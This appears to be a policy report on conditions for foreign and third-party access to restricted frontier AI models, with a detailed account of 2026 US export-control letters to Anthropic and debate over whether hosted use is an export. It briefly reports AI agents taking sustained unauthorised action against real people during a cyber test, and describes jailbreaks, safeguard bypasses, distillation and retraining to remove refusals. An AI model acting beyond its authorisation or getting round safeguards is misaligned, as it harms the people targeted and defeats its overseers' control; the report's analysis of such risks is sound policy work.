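# Conditions for supervised foreign and third-party access to restricted frontier AI models

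## Restricted models and the kinds of access to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers sell most of them to anyone who opens an account. A restricted model is one that its developer or a government withholds from general release because of what it can do, allowing access only to chosen users. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, Anthropic let a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it under a programme called Glasswing. Two months later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models until the end of June.

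A restriction can also cover only some of a model's functions. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the general public for demanding work, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But the company says that users need separate verification for the model's cybersecurity functions, as UNIAN reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

Two kinds of limits produce that difference. Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and classifiers that limit what the model will do for a user. Access conditions are the legal and contractual terms on which the provider, the company that develops and serves the model, gives someone access to it.

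### The ability in question

The restrictions described so far are a response to models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured repeatedly. AISI mainly uses cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that a model must work through from an initial foothold.

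"The Last Ones", the cyber range that AISI used in April, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve. Both ranges were small networks with no defenders.

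AISI then spent five months on a harder test, "Zero Energy", which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches each machine for intruders, with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the model is given only the goal of recovering a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password for the research network. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026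 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Several conditions made the test easier for the attacker. AISI turned the models' safeguards off, no human team was defending the network, and one of the standard Windows protections for passwords did not run. A mistake in a router's settings also gave the models direct access to internal servers that they should have had to work to reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Tests on real software and hardware also show limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard"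 challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its figures "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models worked in ways the institute had not seen before. The best models seem able to take over a reasonably well-built network, at least when they start from a foothold inside it and nobody is monitoring it, so it matters who can use them and with which safeguards on.

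### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, gave graded access to AI models its usual name, "structured access". Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that researchers were taking too narrow a view when they debated which findings, code and models to publish and which to keep back, because a trained model is both a tool and a file of numbers, the weights, set by training. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run, copy and alter the model without the developer. But a developer can keep the file and still let others use the model in limited ways.

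He thinks withholding part of the information is not a workable substitute, because no level of disclosure allows only good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the final piece of code it needs to produce text. Users either got no text or found replacement code online and could use the full model. A developer also can't take information back once it is out, or stop recipients from passing it on.

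Shevlane called for two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purposes, and which functions are available. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. The first kind is worth little without the second, because a user who can retrain a model can train it not to refuse requests.

### Four levels of access

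It is convenient to rank the forms of access by how much a user could still do if the provider cut the connection.

Ordinary hosted access is the most limited kind. The user works over a network, the provider keeps the model on machines it controls, and all the model's safeguards are on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Training makes the model refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, which are programs trained to label text or a model's internal activity as harmless or suspect, check the traffic as it passes. Further detection systems search for abuse afterwards.

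Users try to get past these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model do what the safeguards should prevent. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one in twelve requests to Astra for the other layers to catch. AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested up to the end of 2025. But its testers had gone from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

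At this level the provider can see the prompts and the answers. It can change the rules, the classifiers or the model itself at any time, and apply stricter limits to an account that looks risky, as OpenAI does. It can also withdraw a single function or a whole account. The user keeps only the answers already received, but can train another model on them. This is called distillation, and it transfers part of the original model's ability without the weights. Shevlane, who calls it model stealing, suggested a quota on queries as one defence.

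The next kind of access is hosted access with some safeguards relaxed, for users whose legitimate work looks like an attack. The current example is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released on 5 November 2026 to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. The provider removes some refusals and relies instead on knowing the customer. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists monitoring specific to cyber tasks, checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and a default requirement that requests come from approved networks.

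So the provider sees at least as much as before and can still change or withdraw everything on its own machines, but it cannot recall work the user has already done. OpenAI reports that the model helped its researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, though outsiders have not verified this count. An exploit is finished attack code, so it still runs after the provider closes the user's account.

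The line between these two levels can also move quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that two weeks after launching GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI began selling models of comparable ability to the public. That somewhat overstates the change if the cyber functions do require separate verification. But the ability is now in a very widely used product, and only model safeguards and an identity check restrict access to it.

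Testing access goes further, because a tester wants to know what the model can do without safeguards. AISI says it normally tests models with the provider's cyber classifiers off and in configurations that no customer can buy. Some testers also want to examine internals, meaning the activity inside the model while it works. Shevlane proposed two ways to allow this without handing over the weights. The researcher can send an analysis program to the developer, who runs it and returns the results, or the developer can open a deeper interface to approved researchers who promise not to share anything that would help rebuild the model.

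As long as the provider hosts the model, it can end the test, replace the version being tested and log the traffic, but it cannot make testers forget what they learned about the model's weak points or construction. Turning the classifiers off also removes an important automatic safeguard. During one cyber test in 2026, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI identified and disclosed the incident. Much of the monitoring during testing therefore falls to the tester.

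The last level is possession of the weights on the user's own machine. The provider sees only what the user chooses to report, cannot change the delivered copy, and has no dependable way to withdraw it. Engineers have tried to give providers some control. Shevlane lists licence keys that expire, weights that work only with a secret key, and networks built so that any tampering ruins their performance, but he calls the whole effort "an uphill struggle". More recent evidence supports his view. In October 2026, AISI reported on protein models whose makers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data before publishing the weights. The filtering was effective, but its effect would not necessarily last after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

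If the provider's own staff run a model in a data centre abroad and the customer never holds the weights, the customer has hosted access rather than this last level of access. However, the building's operator and another state may be able to obtain the weights.

### Four kinds of user

The level of access determines what a user can do. The type of user also affects what a provider can lawfully or prudently offer, and four types raise different difficulties.

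A foreign government may want the model to defend its own systems or to attack someone else's, and a provider is unlikely to be able to enforce its terms by suing. A foreign company is easier to bind by contract, but it is subject to another country's laws and security services. A foreign employee of a domestic company may work in California beside colleagues who have full access. Under American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual (broadly, a refugee or someone granted asylum), so a rule about foreigners can exclude some members of a team and not others. Mondaq describes a lawsuit that Legion, a legal technology company, brought over the June restriction. Legion says its business was significantly harmed when its Canadian staff lost access.

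An outside evaluator is a public or private body, independent of the provider, that tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. The term applies regardless of nationality, so an engineer at AISI in London counts as both an outside evaluator and an employee of a foreign government. A provider has good reason to give her more access than a paying customer because of her work as an evaluator.

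In September 2026 the second description of the engineer briefly counted for more with others, though her work and employer had not changed. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had done their own testing. The British government says that it has since worked with the White House to retain access. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before its release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

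### Five questions for any arrangement

Every access arrangement, however informal, determines who may use a model, which model or version they get, what they may use it for, who monitors them, and what happens if they break the terms.

In Shevlane's main example, GPT-3, OpenAI set all the terms of access. Approved users reached the models through an interface on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI generally allowed some purposes, forbade others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It monitored use itself, and the penalty for breaking the rules was loss of access. Its main concern was mass-produced disinformation.

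The answers have changed since then, beginning with who can get access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) discussed structured access as a way to let academics study industry models that they could not afford to build, and raised concerns about fairness between research institutions. By June 2026, nationality could decide whether someone got access. Monitoring has changed as well. Shevlane wrote mostly about what users might do with a model, whereas OpenAI now plans for two routes to severe harm: a malicious user, and a model that takes unauthorised actions with no malicious user present. Vetting customers is therefore no longer enough to ensure safety, even if they are entirely honest.

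The largest change is in who decides on access. Shevlane left legal methods of control aside, but he recognized that his scheme would concentrate power in the hands of developers. He argued that publishing the weights lets each user do as they like but gives them no power over what others do. In his view, sharing that power requires putting access decisions under wider governance, through public standards or an independent body. This argument is good within a single country, but it is much weaker for a hospital in Toronto or a ministry in Berlin, which has no more say over the US government's decisions than over a US developer's.

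All these arrangements are also under time pressure. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, performed on cyber tasks like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open models will match closed models' more recent jumps, but the NCSC's Haigh expects the ability that Zero Energy measured to reach open-weight models during 2027. If he is right, access terms that take a year to negotiate may come into force after open-weight models already have the ability those terms were meant to contain.

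## The American restrictions of 2026 and the conditions for lifting them

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, relaxed the ban after two weeks and withdrew it four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took these steps in three letters to the company. The letters show in unusual detail what a government may ask for before it lets foreigners use a restricted model.

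The letters concern only Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out together on 9 June. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to partners in the Glasswing programme. Claude Mythos Preview is an earlier model, from April, and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, after the restrictions had ended.

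### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the two models came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. He had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked parts of it. The change reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

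The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, uses the measurements to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part in the framework can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes even to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

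Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only stops agencies from basing a licence requirement on section 3, not on other laws, because section 5 preserves every power that those laws already give them. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Commerce could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without breaching the order's wording.

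The order does not address access for foreign governments or customers. It calls for trusted partners who will strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and a separate provision on access mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's first letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a specified transaction. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

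The most detailed account of its terms is in HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic needed an individually validated licence, which officials grant on a specific application, to send either model out of the United States, from one foreign country to another, or between users within a foreign country. It also needed a licence for any deemed export, meaning a release to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The requirement was to last until Commerce revised or withdrew it in another letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Lutnick threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

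Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law, and lawyers dispute whether they cover remote use of a model. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

The order did not bar Americans in the United States from using either model, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, and switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

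Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its domestic ones and had no advance notice, so it could obey the nationality rule only by shutting down access worldwide.

### Disputed reasons

According to the Reuters report, Lutnick's letter said officials saw a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. But *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he named the risk without presenting evidence for it.

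Anthropic gave its own explanation the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the workaround. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

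The dispute is about how much the Amazon finding mattered. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* puts the number at over a hundred and quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

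Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome of its tests, but it says that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's comparison is sound, this particular bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The comparison can't rule out a wider bypass of Fable 5, which would matter a great deal because its underlying model is Mythos 5.

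An administration official gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and had sent the letter when that failed. According to the official, the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. On this account, the government used export control because it was the available tool for gaining time to strengthen its defences. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 before its release and had approved its deployment. Both accounts can be true only if the government changed its mind or different officials told the company different things.

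Semafor reported that officials also worried that some Mythos partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, were too closely linked to China. The government was already in a feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. The feud makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason to act.

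### The letter of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown took part in the talks with Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance, which reduced friction.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The longest quotations from this letter are in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in Annex A or to their foreign employees. Its own foreign employees could also use the model again. The annex covers more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's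 *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Neither outlet gives the full list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex "at any time", and the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

Under the clause on employees, access depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. An Indian engineer could now use Mythos 5 at a listed bank but not at an unlisted one. The quoted text does not require the government or Anthropic to check such employees individually, so the bank has to screen them through its own hiring and security checks. The clause also solved a practical problem for Anthropic, because a provider can recognise an organisation's account far more easily than the nationality of everyone who uses it.

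Access to Mythos 5 was restored first, even though it has fewer safeguards, because its protection lies mostly in knowing who the users are, and the government could settle that with a list. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its protection depended on the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had bypassed, and its restrictions stayed in place.

The annex also did not restore access for many of the roughly 200 firms that had been able to use Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June. Semafor reported that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access, and that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

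### The letter of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had made three commitments in return. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) sets them out and quotes the letter most fully. The law firm represented Legion in its lawsuit over the order, so it isn't neutral, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the same three commitments from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw.

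Anthropic first agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says this includes a duty to report them. Anthropic's announcement gives some idea of what the commitment involves. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flags more harmless programming requests. It was also setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new jailbreaks. None of the published accounts gives a standard for deciding whether this is enough.

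Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models. This is the broadest commitment because it covers models that the company hasn't built yet. In its announcement, Anthropic promised selected government bodies early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. The June executive order invites developers to do something similar voluntarily, but Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

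The last commitment was to inform the government of malicious activity, which according to Baran means activity involving Fable or Mythos. Anthropic announced that it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication. The published accounts don't define malicious activity or specify how quickly Anthropic must report it and how much it must reveal about the customer. These details matter most to foreign users, because a ministry in Berlin, for example, would be sending its security work through a company that has promised to report suspicious use to another government.

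Anthropic's announcement also includes promises that are not in the reported terms of the letter, such as computing power for government research and work towards a common industry standard. According to Spencer Fane, the specific terms of the three commitments have not been disclosed, so the announcement is only a guide to what Anthropic accepted.

These commitments do not match the original justification. Lutnick had imposed the controls because of the risk of diversion, in which a controlled item or ability passes to an unauthorised user or purpose. In his 30 June letter, he said that the bureau had re-evaluated that risk, yet none of the three commitments requires Anthropic to verify nationality or investigate who is behind an account. Better safeguards reduce what an unauthorised user can get from the model, and reporting may expose some of those users. Both measures would do less against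 a patient intelligence service that used an ordinary-looking account and asked for nothing the classifiers block.

Commerce also kept the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", so Anthropic could face restrictions again even if it kept its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring the requirement, makes no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal, and gives customers no protection. Legion dropped its case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the courts didn't add these safeguards either.

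### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, the science policy office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, to restrict a model before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request by the US government to an American AI company.

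OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement said that these partners' participation had been "shared with the government", which could simply mean that officials received a list. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved the companies, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

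OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But the company also said in its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch.

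On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) summarises the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and says that the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's Daybreak programme now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

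The CNBC report relies on two anonymous sources, but it is consistent with what Anthropic had said publicly. On 30 June, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and international Glasswing partners. The export controls had already been lifted, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give any of them access. The government was therefore still involved in choosing users after the legal requirement that began its involvement had ended.

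### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that all this amounts to a licensing system. He says the government now determines the standards that models must meet, who can use them early and when companies may release them. He argues that developers go along with this because they saw what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together did.

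The evidence is best on the choice of users. Annex A was a government list of permitted organisations, and Altman's memo and the CNBC report describe officials approving customers for models that needed no export licence. The evidence on timing is also good. GPT-5.6 went on general release after the government agreed, and Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The evidence on standards is weaker because the cyber benchmarks are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the government applies a consistent standard or decides case by case.

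Conner's argument also depends on the threat being real, because a request that a company can safely refuse is not a licence requirement. The most useful evidence is the account of the official who spoke to Axios on 12 June, who described a request to pause, a refusal, and then an order backed by criminal penalties. If the person close to Anthropic is right instead, and the government had approved Fable 5 before release, the order was not a punishment for refusing. But that would mean developers can't rely on approval, which gives them even more reason to keep officials satisfied.

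The administration's defenders can point to the order's disclaimer and to the White House's statement that participation is voluntary. They can add that Commerce's formal restriction covered only foreign persons, applied to one company's models and lasted 18 days. No published rule requires developers to apply for permission before building or releasing a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds the legal basis novel but acknowledges that Commerce was using the tools it had against what it saw as a serious threat. It also notes that Commerce could still adopt narrower controls with published technical thresholds. Developers have also continued to release models, including public models from OpenAI in November that are comparable to GPT-6 Cyber.

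This reply is correct about the law, but Conner's claim is about what happens when a company refuses a request. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest cyber models in June and July. It is less certain that the practice has become a settled system for all frontier developers, because the evidence comes mainly from two companies over about six weeks and includes no developer that refused a request after June and faced the consequences.

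The American process falls short of ordinary licensing, in which applicants can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal. On 3 August five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and the process for rebuttal and appeal. They also asked how the government would avoid disrupting access for allied users and for foreign employees who pose no security risk (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Schiff's office, 2026). Anthropic has taken a similar position, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

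The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Relations with Anthropic had improved by 2 September, when Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and explained that the company had done what the government asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it prevented American developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

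## Whether use of a hosted model from abroad is an export

In his June letters, Lutnick assumed that Anthropic exports a model whenever a foreigner uses it, even if the model never leaves Anthropic's machines. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law because it targets the "mere usage" of a model. If Lutnick's assumption is right, the Commerce Department already has power over almost every foreign customer of an American AI company; otherwise, it needs a new law or a narrower theory.

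### The legal terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. A machine tool is a commodity, and the drawings needed to build it are technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Its rule on deemed exports, which are releases to a foreign person inside the country, covers technology and source code (the text that programmers write) "but not object code" (the version that a computer runs). A deemed export is treated as going to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

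Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), someone releases technology or source code by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or by exchanging either with them orally or in writing.

Two Canadians who use the same model can therefore raise different questions, depending on where they are. For a user in Toronto, the question is whether anything controlled left the United States, while for one in San Jose it is whether the provider revealed technology or source code to her.

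### The grounds for the letter of 12 June

BIS can send an "is informed" letter without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, usually for dealings with specific buyers. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

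Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown summarises. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence end use or end user in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

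Section 744.22 is a poor fit for a worldwide order because it concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the military-intelligence risk a factual basis, but says there is no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. A blanket ban makes some sense because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Brazilian customer, but the order did not restrict Americans in the United States, and the officer could pose as one of them too.

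Section 4817 isn't limited to those countries, but it comes with a procedure. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said § 4817(b)(2)(B) required. S&P Global reported that Kessler justified skipping that review by saying that only licences need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That reason may hold for § 744.22, but it does not obviously cover § 4817. Commerce was relying on both provisions, and § 4817 is apparently slower to use than § 744.22, which applies only to certain countries.

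Neither provision changes the meaning of "export". Commerce can use them to require a licence for an export, but it still has to show that an export took place.

### The government's argument

Commerce's best argument that hosted use is an export has three premises:

1. The model is technology subject to the export regulations.
2. A provider releases the model to a user by answering the user's prompt.
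3. The user is a foreign person.

If all three are true, answering the prompt is an export or a deemed export, and Commerce can require a licence for it.

A model is plausibly technology, at least if "model" means the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the regulations, so the model does not have to be on the government's list of controlled items. However, information counts as technology only if it is necessary for some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify one. Commerce could perhaps fix this by naming software for carrying out cyberattacks as that item.

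Anthropic could have replied that Fable 5 was already public. Under § 734.7, the regulations do not cover "published" technology or software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible. It is weak for the weights, since customers could not download them, and weaker still for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. But it is a good reply to the government's theory that answering prompts discloses the model, because on that theory Anthropic had already disclosed Fable 5 to anyone who opened an account before the letter arrived.

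The claim that answering a prompt releases the model is much harder to defend. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that an inspection must actually reveal technology or source code to count as a release, so "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code.

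BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service for years. According to a summary by DeButts (2014), BIS concluded that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the regulations as long as the provider did not export controlled software or technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). A later opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) is closer to the case of a hosted model because it concerned customers who use all of a program's features in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts concluded that providers could serve customers abroad this way without an export licence. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

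The 2016 rule also states, more generally, that the regulations "do not control services as such", with narrow exceptions including help with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. Commerce could reply that its cloud opinions concerned ordinary programs, while a frontier model gives users knowledge and skill they lack. That is a real difference, but it concerns the content of the answers and does not show that the provider has released the model.

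Commerce has a better argument based on distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities using only its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it through a difficult and inefficient process. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

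The comparison isn't perfect. The object code exclusion applies only to transfers inside the United States, and sending a program abroad is an export even if it is only object code. Distillation also copies abilities, which may worry a government more than the loss of source code would. But it produces a different model without revealing the original's weights, so it doesn't fit the definition of release. Because distillation takes a very large number of queries, the risk would at most justify limits on bulk querying, not a licence requirement for a programmer in Toronto who asks one question.

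The premise about foreign persons is true of many users, but it doesn't help Commerce much because the June letter didn't distinguish between destinations, as export rules normally do. A transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be prohibited.

Under the current text, Commerce probably could not justify a licence requirement for ordinary hosted use, though it would have a much better case for requiring one for the weights. It has not given up the broader theory that hosted use can be an export. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the "deemed export" of the models no longer required a licence, as quoted by Fox Business.

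### Answers as controlled technology

A narrower theory applies export controls to the model's answers. If a model gives a user abroad the information needed to build a controlled radar component, the provider has sent that information out of the country, whether or not it has released the model.

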